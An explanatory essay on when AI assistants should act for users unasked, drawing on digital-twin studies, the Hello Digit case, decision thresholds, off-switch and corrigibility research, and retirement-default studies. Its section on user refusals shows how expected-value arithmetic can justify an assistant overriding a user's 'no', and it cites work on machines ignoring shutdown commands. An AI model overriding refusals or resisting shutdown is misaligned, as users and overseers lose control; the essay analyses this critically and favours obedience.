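People's answers vary around the average for three reasons: general tendencies, such as rating most things highly; particular views, such as liking most music but hating jazz; and noise, which changes when they answer again. In the data from Toubia and colleagues, about 61% of this variation was stable over time, and nearly all of the stable part came from particular views. The language model captured about a tenth of the variation in those views, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58%, so a better predictor could capture much more.

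Across four datasets, Ahn and colleagues found that the average of other people's answers was a more accurate prediction for each person than the language model's. This comparison is demanding for the language model, which hadn't seen those answers, but companies that make assistants have many users and could learn about one from what the others do. Ahn and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on other people's answers and the person's own records, and it explained two to three times as much of the individual variation as the language model did.

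Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, which examined whether twins could replace some of the people in a study. The twins often reproduced the average effect of an experiment but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Shuffling the twins so that everyone gets a stranger's would leave the group's average unchanged. A company that tests its assistant only on averages could therefore conclude that the assistant understands its users, even if it would do just as well with their profiles mixed up.

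Park and colleagues' survey results are much better. Their predictions covered about two-thirds of the gap in accuracy between guessing the most common answer and people's own consistency in repeating their answers. The newer model may be part of the reason, and the questions probably matter too. Many were about politics, religion and trust in institutions, which participants had discussed in their interviews or answered related questions about. Ahn and colleagues also found that their model did far better on support for policies than on other questions. But in Park and colleagues' study, two hours of interview and a long survey didn't improve predictions of how much real money participants would share or risk, a kind of choice that assistants need to predict if they spend money.

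The most useful information may be what someone did the last time they faced the same decision. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) used language models to predict how individual finance chiefs would answer a recurring survey about their expectations. It reports that the predictions were best when the models had the person's answers to earlier surveys, and weak for first-time respondents. By the same logic, an assistant that has seen its user renew a newspaper subscription three times after being reminded has better evidence about the next renewal than one with a long profile of the user's personality. For a new kind of decision, the assistant has no such record, and its prediction may be little better than a guess about people in general.

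### Why a predicted choice is not a prediction of welfare

Even if these problems disappeared and a twin matched its person every time, it would still reproduce the choices they wish they didn't make. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to pick a snack for the following week, then let them change their minds when the time came. Many who had picked a healthy snack switched to a less healthy one. For someone who switched from an apple to a chocolate bar, a perfect twin would predict both choices. An assistant couldn't decide which to order from those predictions alone, because they don't show whether the planned or the immediate choice better serves the person.

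People also make mistakes about how they will feel. Psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked young academics how happy they would be in the years after a decision about their tenure, and compared the answers with reports from people who had already gone through it. The young academics greatly overestimated how long being turned down would make them unhappy. A model trained on their predictions would learn the same mistake. Asking people again two weeks later doesn't catch it, since they can make the same mistake both times. So the 79.5% consistency that Park and colleagues measured limits how well a model can predict people's answers, but it doesn't measure how well people know what is good for them.

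An assistant's actions can change what its user wants, which can make its predictions come true. If it declines invitations because it predicts that its user likes quiet evenings, after a year the user may have fewer friends to go out with and spend most evenings at home. A developer who looked only at accuracy would count this as an improvement. A fairer test would randomly split users who agreed to take part into two groups, have the assistant leave some invitations alone for one group, and later compare how satisfied the groups were. This still relies on people's reports about their own lives, but it measures what happened to them rather than whether the assistant predicted what they would do.

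### Seeing one's own ideals in other people

When people decide what is good for someone else, they tend to start from what they think is good for themselves. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), economists Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels had some participants decide which payments others could choose from, with smaller amounts available early and larger ones later. Many removed the early payments and believed that this helped the others, even though they could have given advice instead.

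Ambuehl and colleagues concluded that the deciders were trying to bring other people's choices into line with their own aspirations. Someone who thinks they should save more will stop a stranger from spending, whether or not the stranger has the same goal. A wish to protect others from a temptation the deciders had trouble resisting themselves would not fully explain their behavior, because they also removed the less patient options when every payment was some way off and nobody could take cash immediately. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found a related tendency among couples, who thought they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

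A language model's default answers can take the place of the user's. Peng and colleagues compared each twin's answers with those of its person and those of the same model told nothing about that person. The twins' answers were closer to the uninformed model's. They also differed from people's answers in consistent ways, showing more trust in other people, more acceptance of algorithms in hiring, and a stronger preference for the option a textbook would recommend. In Toubia and colleagues' study, about 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that would have halved their risk of death from a flu outbreak, but only 4% of their twins did. An assistant with the same bias would greatly overestimate how often its user would agree to the sensible option.

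Better information can weaken this pull toward the default. Park and colleagues found that a model given only demographics matched the uninformed model's survey answers 75% of the time and the person's 61% of the time. With the interview and surveys, it matched the person 73% of the time and the uninformed model 64%. In the money games, though, the twins were as unrealistically rational with the extra information as without it. None of these experiments let the model restrict anyone's options, so they don't directly repeat the test that Ambuehl and colleagues ran on people. But they suggest that an assistant is more likely to impose its own idea of good sense when a decision involves money than when it involves opinions the user has already shared.

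### Hello Digit

Hello Digit, a San Francisco company, sold an app for people who had trouble saving. Customers paid $5 a month and gave the app access to their checking accounts. For years, its algorithm analyzed each account to forecast how much the customer could spare and when, then moved the money into a savings account held in the company's name. Customers had asked for automatic saving but didn't approve each transfer.

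Hello Digit promised that its savings app "never transfers more than you can afford", but according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the app routinely took too much. The customer's next payment then overdrew the account, and the bank charged a fee. Customers complained about this every day. The company had promised to refund these fees but often refused, and it received nearly 70,000 refund requests from 2017 onward.

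The bureau issued an order against the company on August 10, 2022. CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC* lists a $2.7 million penalty, at least $68,145 for customers whose requests the company had turned down, and a ban on further misleading claims about the tool. The violation was deceiving people about how well the algorithm worked and who would pay for its mistakes. Regulators didn't object to the algorithm moving people's money without asking each time. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company* (2022), a law firm's account, adds that the company had known from the start that its algorithm couldn't precisely predict a suitable amount.

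The number of refund requests doesn't show how often the forecasts were wrong, because the bureau didn't say how many transfers the app made. Most may have been harmless, and some customers presumably saved money that they would otherwise have spent. But a checking account's history doesn't include a promise to lend a sister $200 on Thursday or an upcoming payment to a mechanic. Moving $20 too little meant saving a bit less that week, while moving $20 too much could trigger a fee larger than the transfer itself. An algorithm that estimated the spare amount correctly on average would still overdraw accounts whenever it guessed too high, unless it left a margin for expenses that weren't in its data.

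## When is acting better than asking?

How sure an assistant should be before it acts depends on how much a mistake would harm the user and whether it could ask instead. Hello Digit's algorithm, for example, needed a high level of confidence before each transfer because overdrafts were so costly. Decision theory has a few short formulas for calculating the confidence required. They imply that an assistant should seldom act unasked when asking is easy. But some versions also allow it to override a user it believes is mistaken, which is a good reason not to use the formulas to decide what the assistant is permitted to do.

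### How sure is sure enough?

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read the email its user had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was higher, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was higher still. To find the cutoffs, Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the program acts and whether the user wants it to.

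These four values reduce to two quantities. Let *B* be what the user gains from the action if they want it, and *C* what they lose from it if they don't. Let *p* be the probability that they want it, and count doing nothing as zero. If the assistant can't ask, acting is worth on average:

*pB − (1 − p)C*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *C/(B + C)*.

For the $40 subscription, *B* is $40. If a mistaken cancellation would cost the user $5 worth of trouble to fix, the threshold is 5/45, or about 0.11. An assistant that couldn't ask should then cancel if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the user wants this. If canceling would instead lose the user an old price for good, at a cost of $200 over the years, the threshold rises to 200/240, or about 0.83. The dollar amounts here and below are invented, but these two cases show how much the answer depends on whether the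 user can undo the action.

### What a question costs

Let *k* be the burden on the user of reading and answering a question. If the answer is reliable, the user gets the benefit whenever they want the action and always avoids the mistake, so asking is worth *pB − k*. Acting is better than asking only if *(1 − p)C* is less than *k*, that is, if *p* is greater than *1 − k/C*.

*B* has dropped out, because a user who wants the cancellation gets it either way. However large the benefit, acting unasked saves only the trouble of the question. If that trouble is worth $1, the thresholds are:

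| Kind of mistake | Average loss per mistake | Act if asking is impossible | Act instead of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to fix | $5 | above 0.11 | above 0.80 |
| Loses an old price for good | $200 | above 0.83 | above 0.995 |
| Loses an old price, but with a veto window | $21.80 | above 0.35 | above 0.95 |

When asking takes little effort, there is therefore much less of a case for acting unasked. If cancelling could lose the user their old price, the assistant should skip the question only if it would be wrong less than once in 200 cancellations. Asking is also better than staying silent whenever *p* is above *k/B*, which is only 0.025 here.

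The last row assumes that the assistant announces the cancellation and waits, and that the user catches 90% of mistakes at a cost of $2 each. The other 10% still cost $200 each, so the average loss per mistake is 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $200, or $21.80. This lowers the threshold for acting when asking is impossible from 0.83 to 0.35. But a user on a long flight can't catch a mistake in time, so for them the threshold is still 0.83. The 0.35 threshold better fits a user who ignores questions but would respond to a notice that they are about to lose something. The 0.95 threshold is also too low, because it treats the notice as free. If reading the notice costs the user 50 cents, the threshold is about 0.98.

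Researchers have started building such comparisons into language-model assistants. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model ask a question only when the expected improvement in its decision outweighed the penalty for asking. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. A model that asks until it is, say, 90% confident treats both tasks alike, even though a wrong diagnosis matters more. When the penalty was small, the new method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. Across all tests, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

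*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also covers users who correct an assistant after it acts. In a household planning task, the paper's method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, asking first often did not help. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly, and they generally asked less the more they reasoned.

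In both studies, the assistant was working out the details of a task it already had. Language models played the users in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests. A user can correct a wrong answer by typing a sentence, but a closed account may be much harder to restore. The results support using the arithmetic to decide when to ask about a requested task, but they don't show that an assistant can estimate *B* and *C* for something nobody requested.

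### What waiting is worth

An assistant can also learn what a user wants by waiting until it can reach them. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed an economic account of the value of such waiting in decisions about land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it as a choice over two periods. An owner who develops land in the first period can't restore it in the second, but one who preserves it can still choose to develop or preserve it then, knowing more about what each option is worth.

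Fisher compares two ways of valuing preservation. In the first, a planner settles the plans for both periods today, using average forecasts. In the second, the planner recognizes that the owner will choose the better use once the facts are known. The second valuation is never lower, and the difference between them is the *option value* of waiting. It is zero if the owner learns nothing by waiting. Fisher shows that the same quantity appears in the theory of business investment, where a firm can gain by delaying construction of a factory until it knows its product's price.

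Suppose the subscription renews in a week, the user lands in three days, and the assistant is 90% sure they would want to cancel. If a mistake would lose the old price, canceling now is worth 0.9 × $40 − 0.1 × $200, or $16 on average. Waiting and then following the user's answer is worth 0.9 × $40, or $36, minus a little for the interruption. Ignoring the interruption, the option value of waiting is $20. If a mistake costs only $5 to fix, canceling now is worth $35.50, and the option value is 50 cents. Waiting is worth forty times as much when the user can't get the old price back, even though the assistant is equally uncertain in both cases.

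The OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for this value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. It also notes that benefits, like costs, can be irreversible. If the provider gives no refunds, letting the subscription renew is as irreversible as losing the old price, though it costs much less.

Delay can also destroy the benefit. A fare may rise at midnight, or a store's refund period may end while the user is asleep. Let *d* be what a user who wants the action loses if the assistant waits for their answer. Acting now is better than waiting when *p* is greater than *C/(C + d)*. If the renewal is a week away, *d* is zero and only certainty could justify acting now. If the subscription renews before the user lands and the provider gives no refund, *d* is the full $40, and the threshold for someone with an old price is 0.83, as it was when asking was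 impossible. If the provider refunds all but $5, *d* is $5 and the threshold is about 0.98. An assistant should therefore check the refund terms before it treats a renewal date as a deadline.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses much the same mathematics to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. In the game, a robot wants to benefit a human but is unsure what she values. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

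If the robot acts at once, it gets the action's average value across good and bad cases. If it waits, a human who chooses well allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. So waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her. For the user with the old price, the robot's incentive to wait is again $20, the difference between $36 and $16.

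A robot has an incentive to wait for a human's decision when the robot is uncertain what the human wants and the human chooses well. That incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the human makes more mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. They also warn that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct, while one with too little confidence would be ineffective.

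Adults also make mistakes, and even a few can change whether acting is better than asking. Suppose a user gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whichever answer is right. When a mistaken cancellation costs $5 to fix, the threshold for acting instead of asking falls from 0.80 to about 0.41, mainly because a user who wrongly says "keep it" loses $40. An assistant that is 60% sure cancelling is right should therefore ask a user who always answers correctly, but act without asking one who makes this many mistakes. When a mistaken cancellation would lose the old price, the threshold barely moves, from 0.995 to about 0.97.

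The user may also lack information that the assistant has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. New code would crash the old system, while old code would fail harmlessly on the new one. If the assistant always waits for her approval, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average payoff is 1.75, because she no longer has to approve or refuse code without knowing which kind it is.

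In that game, the assistant can't tell her what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if it can pass on everything it has observed, the outcome is no worse when it leaves the decision to her. An assistant can usually tell a user what it knows about a subscription in two sentences, such as "You haven't opened this in eight months, and it renews tomorrow for $40. If you cancel, you will lose your old price." Asking a question that includes this information therefore removes most of this argument for acting alone.

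### When the user says no

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up to the off-switch paper, compares a robot that obeys every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what a person prefers and then does whatever it estimates the person would like best. It proves that the second robot does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of the person is right. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person always gives the best order.

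Uncomfortably, this reasoning can justify canceling a subscription that the user has asked to keep. Let *p* now be the probability that canceling would be *good for* the user, and suppose the assistant puts it at 0.95. The assistant asks, and the user says to keep the subscription. If the assistant thinks this user is wrong one time in ten, Bayes' rule lowers *p* to about 0.68. But when a mistake costs $5 to fix, *p* only has to exceed 0.11 for the assistant to act, so it should cancel despite the refusal. Even if the user were wrong only one time in a hundred, *p* would be about 0.16, still above the threshold. By this arithmetic, the assistant had no reason to ask, because it would have canceled whatever the user said.

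For Horvitz, *p* was the probability that the user had a certain goal, and a clear "no" largely settles that. The problem arises when *p* measures predicted welfare instead, because a refusal is then only one more piece of evidence, and a confident enough forecast can outweigh it. Maximizing expected value can then conflict with respecting the user's choice, and overriding a refusal is hard paternalism if the user knew what they were refusing. A designer could count the value people place on deciding for themselves as part of *C*. The agent would then override refusals less often, but a large enough predicted benefit would still justify doing so.

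Milli and colleagues also found in simulations that a robot whose model left out some of what the person cared about obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant factors obeyed more often and still did better than one that always obeyed. An assistant that models a newspaper subscriber in terms of money and logins, but not their concern about local reporting, makes the first, more dangerous mistake and would treat every decision to renew as an error.

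They suggest that a robot obey at first while it checks whether its model can account for the orders it receives. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a machine with a wrong model of a person's preferences may ignore an instruction to shut down. If it mistakes something the person dislikes for something they like, it may misread what the instruction implies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, quotes Carey's proposal to develop systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified part of them works, even if their model of human values is wrong.

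### Keeping permission out of the calculation

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that applies a similar idea to assistants. At each moment the assistant can stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering something the user can reject, such as a suggestion or a draft. The assistant adds up the expected benefits of each option, including long-term benefits the user would endorse, and subtracts the downsides of interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy. It stays silent unless another option is worth more. The value of silence includes option value, which here is the chance to step in later with better information.

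Before comparing anything, however, the assistant discards every action that the user hasn't authorized or that is too likely to cause severe harm. It looks up authorization in a *permission ledger*, a record of what the user has allowed, for what purpose and until when. The ledger is separate from the assistant's beliefs about the user, and only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter it. Tang and colleagues insist that authorization "cannot be only a soft penalty" that enough expected benefit would offset. If the assistant doesn't know whether it has permission, it can still ask.

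Under the threshold formulas alone, a rise in confidence from 0.79 to 0.81 can make the assistant cancel something instead of asking. With a separate ledger, greater confidence never creates permission. If a user has accepted the assistant's last three proposals to cancel something, the assistant should think it more likely that they will accept a fourth, but it has no more authority to cancel without asking than it had before. If the user says to keep the newspaper and the ledger records this, cancelling it is no longer an option, even though the assistant still puts the chance of a benefit at 0.68.

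The ledger check can also be simple enough to test thoroughly, like Carey's small verified part. It would block an unauthorized cancellation even if the assistant's model of the user were badly wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a related design that scores deference to humans separately from task success and ranks it higher, so success can't make up for lost deference.

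Like OpenAI's rule about forecasts, this protection means users miss some benefits. If the ledger doesn't cover cancellations, the assistant lets a subscription renew while the user is on a flight, even when it is 99% sure the user would want to cancel and a mistaken cancellation would cost only $5 to fix.

A ledger can also record more than the user meant to allow, as the "always allow" setting did for the man selling things online. And somebody has to turn a request such as "help me spend less" into entries. If a language model does this by guessing what the user would be happy with, the scope still depends on its forecasts. Permission also doesn't give the assistant a reason to act, since a user may have authorized cancellations of up to $50 in general without wanting this one. The assistant still needs the thresholds to decide when to use its authority.

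Tang and colleagues offer the framework as a way to analyze assistants, and don't assume that existing products calculate all this. They also compared 13 datasets and studies of proactive assistance. None followed individual users over a long period, so this evidence can't show whether such assistants leave people better off in the long run.

### The twentieth question of the day

The off-switch game assumes that questions don't burden the human. Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, drop this assumption and let the game run for many rounds. They imagine a household robot that checks with its owner before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate. It would almost never do anything unwelcome, but it would be so annoying that it would be practically useless. When questions burden the human, the best policy is sometimes to act without asking, and Freedman and Gleave think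 this could be acceptable if the robot judges its own uncertainty well.

In the subscription case, asking is the best choice at some level of confidence only if a question costs less than *BC/(B + C)*. This limit is about $4.44 when a mistake is easy to fix and $33 when it loses the user the old price. The first question of the day might cost the user $1, but the twentieth, in the middle of a meeting, could easily cost more than $4.44. An assistant that pesters its user with trivial questions makes each further question more expensive, so a developer who applied the formulas mechanically would reward it with more license to act alone.

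Better timing can make questions less disruptive. Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read longer emails before LookOut offered help, so the program adjusted its delay to the length of the message. An assistant could collect questions that aren't urgent and send them together once a day. If this reduced the cost of each question to 20 cents, the probability threshold for making an easily fixed cancellation without asking would rise from 0.80 to 0.96. Tang and colleagues suggest setting an overall limit on interruptions and counting how many unneeded ones a user receives per hour.

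A budget would also correct a flaw in treating each question separately. At $1 a question, an assistant that did so would ask about a $40 saving even if there were only a 3% chance that the user wanted it. The user would say no to about 97 of every 100 such questions and would soon stop reading them, making their answers unreliable.

### Confidence that the assistant hasn't earned

All these thresholds assume that the assistant's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that users want about 90% of the actions it gives a 90% chance of being wanted. Suppose the assistant can't ask, the old price is at stake, and it is 97% confident that the user wants the cancellation. By its estimate, cancelling is worth $32.80 on average. But if users want only 75% of the cancellations it is that confident about, they lose an average of $20 per cancellation. Language models miss a lot about individuals, so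 an error of this size is quite possible.

Thresholds close to 1 are also hard to check. A developer would need to see about 600 comparable predictions without a mistake to be reasonably sure that an assistant is wrong less than once in 200 cancellations. No one has that many subscriptions, so most of the evidence would have to come from other people, and the developer would learn little from it about the person who pays for a newspaper they don't read.

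When an assistant searches thousands of messages for ways to help, it acts where its estimates of the benefit are highest, and some of those estimates are high only because they are wrong. Its predictions could be right on average over everything it considers and still be too optimistic about the actions it takes.

The assistant also may not learn from experience. Tang and colleagues point out that an assistant sees how people respond when it intervenes, but when it stays silent it can't observe whether they needed help. A question usually gets an answer that the assistant can compare with its prediction, so asking is worth somewhat more than the formulas imply, especially while the assistant still knows little about the user.

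## What do defaults show about deciding for people who stay silent?

When an assistant acts without asking, the user will often say nothing, and may approve or may not have noticed. Economists have studied this kind of silence for decades through *defaults*, the outcomes people get if they make no choice. Defaults can change people's lives substantially, sometimes for the better, but staying with one is weak evidence of approval, because many people who stay would also have stayed with the opposite default.

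### A pension nobody had to choose

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000), the best-known study, examined a large American health care and insurance company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), a workplace retirement account. Until April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. The company automatically enrolled everyone hired from then on unless they opted out, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a safe investment with low returns. Employees could change the rate or the fund at any time. The choice of funds and the rules for matching contributions stayed the same.

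Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, once each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months.

| | Had to sign up | Enrolled by default |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in the plan | 37% | 86% |
| Participants contributing exactly 3% | 11% | 76% |
| Average contribution among participants | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |

The new default helped the people who had been least likely to join. Participation had ranged from 13% to 68% across pay groups, and now ranged from 80% to 95%. But the default also led some people away from the contribution rate they would have chosen. If automatic enrollment had only brought in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53% of the new employees would have been contributing 3%. The actual figure was 65%, so roughly one new employee in eight was contributing 3% but would otherwise have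 picked another rate, most likely a higher one. Only 1% of earlier hires had chosen both the 3% rate and the money market fund, while 61% of new hires had both.

Average contributions across all employees, including those outside the plan, still rose from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%. That advantage might not last, because when employees have to sign up themselves, more of them do so over the years, and at higher contribution rates. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes the published version of the study on simulations in which employees who stayed at the default ended up with less in total after only a few years.

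### The long-run effect on saving

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied this problem at nine companies that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after each change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early research did, suggests that these policies raise saving by 2.6% of income, but Choi and colleagues estimate 0.6%.

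Several things shrink the effect. Employees who have to enroll themselves catch up. Many people leave their jobs early and forfeit part of the employer's contribution, and departing employees cash out 42% of the money in their accounts. People also refuse the automatic increases far more often than economists had thought. An earlier study estimated that about 85% accepted them, but it mostly counted people as accepting if they hadn't opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions actually went up, and in 21 plans only 43% of employees accepted the first increase. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard the figure was 63%, and Choi and colleagues suspect that employees in the 21 plans found each increase harder to overlook.

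Nine companies is a small sample, and the estimate assumes that people who change jobs move to a company with the same kind of plan and behave as they did before. But the employees' catching up matters when judging an assistant by what it gets done. If an assistant cancels a subscription that its user would have canceled two months later, it has saved them two payments, not a year's worth. And users who rarely object to an announced cancellation may still object once the newspaper stops coming.

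### Why people stay

Defaults also affect decisions outside pensions. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering nearly 74,000 people, each comparing a group that had to opt in with a group that had to opt out. For yes-or-no decisions, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points on average. But the results varied enormously. Defaults clearly increased uptake in 46 cases, had no clear effect in ten, and reduced uptake in two. They tended to have the largest effects on consumer purchases, an area where assistants do much of their work.

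Researchers have several explanations for why people stay with a default, and more than one can apply to the same person. One is that changing a default takes effort, so people put it off. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, 92% of automatically enrolled participants were still at the full default after the first month, but only 57% were after 15 months. This decline looks like people slowly getting around to making a change.

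People may also take a default as advice. Some long-serving employees, whom the company had never enrolled automatically, joined the plan only after the change. They had to pick their own fund, so procrastination can't explain why they chose the money market fund much more often than colleagues who had joined earlier. Apparently they thought the company was recommending it.

Loss aversion is a third explanation. Just as people often want more money to part with a gift than they would have paid for it, an employee who already has a retirement account may value it more than an employee who is deciding whether to open one.

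Finally, people may not notice that there is anything to decide. In a field experiment on banners asking website visitors about tracking cookies, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) found that many people closed the banner without choosing. Their survey also found a lot of confusion about what closing the banner does.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how strongly each study's design suggested that the default was recommended, made it feel like the status quo, or made it hard to opt out of. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed to be recommended or to be the status quo. The difficulty of opting out made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. In practice it can vary a great deal. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarized statement. *The Limits of Defaults* reports that, across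 four experiments and several pilot studies, defaults strongly influenced people who decided quickly but had little or no effect on those who took longer.

If an assistant cancels a user's newspaper and the user says nothing, each explanation suggests a different reason for the silence. The user may want the newspaper back but not have gotten around to resubscribing. They may assume the assistant had a good reason, in which case their silence is no further evidence that it was right. They may have gotten used to the extra $40 and now see paying for the newspaper as a loss. Or they may not know the newspaper was canceled.

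### Counting silence as success

A lawsuit produced a test close to the subscription case. Between 2000 and 2007, a telemarketing company called Suntasia charged hundreds of thousands of people an average of $239 each for essentially worthless subscriptions. Rea (2017) explains in *Study Shows Default Choices Matter, Especially for Poorer, Less Educated Individuals* that the court required the company to let customers choose whether to continue. Some customers lost their subscriptions unless they asked to keep them, and 99.8% of those subscriptions ended. Others had to cancel by phone or mail, and just over a third did.

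Both groups had bought the same thing, but they differed in what happened to people who did nothing. That default determined the outcome for more than 60 people in every 100, so their silence isn't evidence of what they wanted. If silence meant approval, most of the second group approved of paying for something worthless, while almost everyone in the first group approved of dropping it.

The case also shows how much good an unrequested cancellation can do. But the court had evidence that the subscriptions were worthless to almost everyone, and an assistant looking at one user's unopened newspaper has no comparable evidence.

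Suppose an assistant cancels a subscription for each of 100 users without asking, and 70 of them wanted it cancelled. If six of the other 30 complain, a developer who counts silence as success would conclude that the assistant was right 94% of the time, when it was right only 70% of the time. Silence is also weak evidence about any particular user. Of the 94 who said nothing, 70 wanted the cancellation, so a user's silence raises the probability that they wanted it only from 70% to about 74%.

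Using complaints to train an assistant would reward it for hiding what it did, because secret cancellations would draw fewer complaints than reported ones. A developer could avoid this by asking a random sample of silent users whether they had noticed the cancellation and whether they wanted it.

Silence can still help show what people want when it is combined with other evidence. Madrian and Shea think most of the employees who stayed in the plan did want to save. Nearly everyone who opted out did so in the first month, and few left afterward, but inertia could explain that pattern. Their better evidence is that earlier hires, who had not been enrolled automatically, kept signing up over the years. Those employees had to act to join, so their behavior is a stronger sign of their preferences than the new employees' silence is of theirs.

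### Making people choose

An organization can also require everyone to decide instead of setting a default. A large financial company did this more or less by accident until late 1997. New employees had 30 days to hand in a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k), and only about 5% didn't, probably because it came in a packet with legally required forms. Then the company switched to a phone system, and employees who didn't call stayed out of the plan.

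In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues compared two groups of new employees at one company. Those hired in early 1997 had to say by a deadline whether they wanted to join the retirement savings plan, while those hired in early 1998 had to call if they wanted to join. After three months, 69% of the first group were in the plan, against 41% of the second, which took about 30 months to reach 69%. The deadline didn't seem to make people choose carelessly, since their savings rates were, if anything, easier to predict from their age, pay and family situation. The company switched from paper forms to phone enrollment at the same time, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of requiring a decision from the effect of that switch.

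Carroll and colleagues then worked out when requiring a choice is better than setting a default. In their model, the wrong default leaves a person worse off every month, and changing it takes effort that varies from month to month. Waiting for an easy month makes sense. But people give too much weight to today's effort compared with later losses, so they can wait too long.

For example, suppose that dealing with an unwanted subscription costs someone between $2.50 and $17.50 worth of trouble, with every amount equally likely in any month, and that they give future costs half the weight of present ones. With these invented figures, the model implies the following:

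| Monthly cost of the wrong default | Average total cost if they can wait | Average total cost if they must decide now |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | about $9 | $10 |
| $7 | about $13 | $10 |
| $40 | $10 | $10 |

Requiring a choice helps people who lose enough for it to matter, but too little each month to stop putting off the decision. Someone losing $1 a month is better off waiting for an easy time to decide, and someone losing $40 a month acts at once without any pressure.

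The best policy therefore depends on how much people procrastinate and how much their needs differ. If their needs are similar and they don't procrastinate much, a default in the middle of the range is best. If their needs vary widely but they procrastinate only mildly, Carroll and colleagues favor a default toward one end of the range, because people whose needs are far from it have a strong reason to act quickly and those close to it can safely delay. If people procrastinate badly, making them choose is best, even when their needs differ only a little.

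Real people are slower to leave a bad default than this suggests. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a plan that contributed 12% of employees' pay by default, far more than most plans do. A quarter of employees still hadn't opted out a year after they were hired. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, where the default was 3%, about half of all employees were still at the full default after 15 months. So many people do opt out of a default that suits few of them, but a sizable minority keep it.

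The user who has paid $40 a month for eight months without opening the subscription doesn't fit the model, under which they should have canceled immediately. They have probably forgotten about it, which the model doesn't account for. A reminder might be enough, but Carroll and colleagues report some discouraging evidence. Researchers mailed a survey about retirement saving to employees who weren't in their company's plan. Of the 123 who answered, 3.3% enrolled in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, but having to think about the plan apparently led few respondents to join.

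All of this assumes that people know better than the planner what suits them. Carroll and colleagues think this is generally true of how much to save, but not of how to invest it, because ordinary households often invest badly. They therefore recommend requiring people to choose how much they save and setting a default for how the money is invested. The same division would suit an assistant. If the user has asked for a plan, the assistant could reasonably pick the cheaper of two otherwise identical ones, but it should leave the decision about the newspaper to the user. It could ask about all of the user's subscriptions at once during setup, when the user is already answering questions, much as the company included its pension form with the tax paperwork.

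### Defaults made for one person

If one default can't suit everyone, a planner might give each person their own. Some pension plans already do a simple version of this by investing employees' savings according to when they are likely to retire. Sunstein, who helped develop the idea of nudging, has argued that personalized defaults could be as convenient as a single default while fitting people much better.

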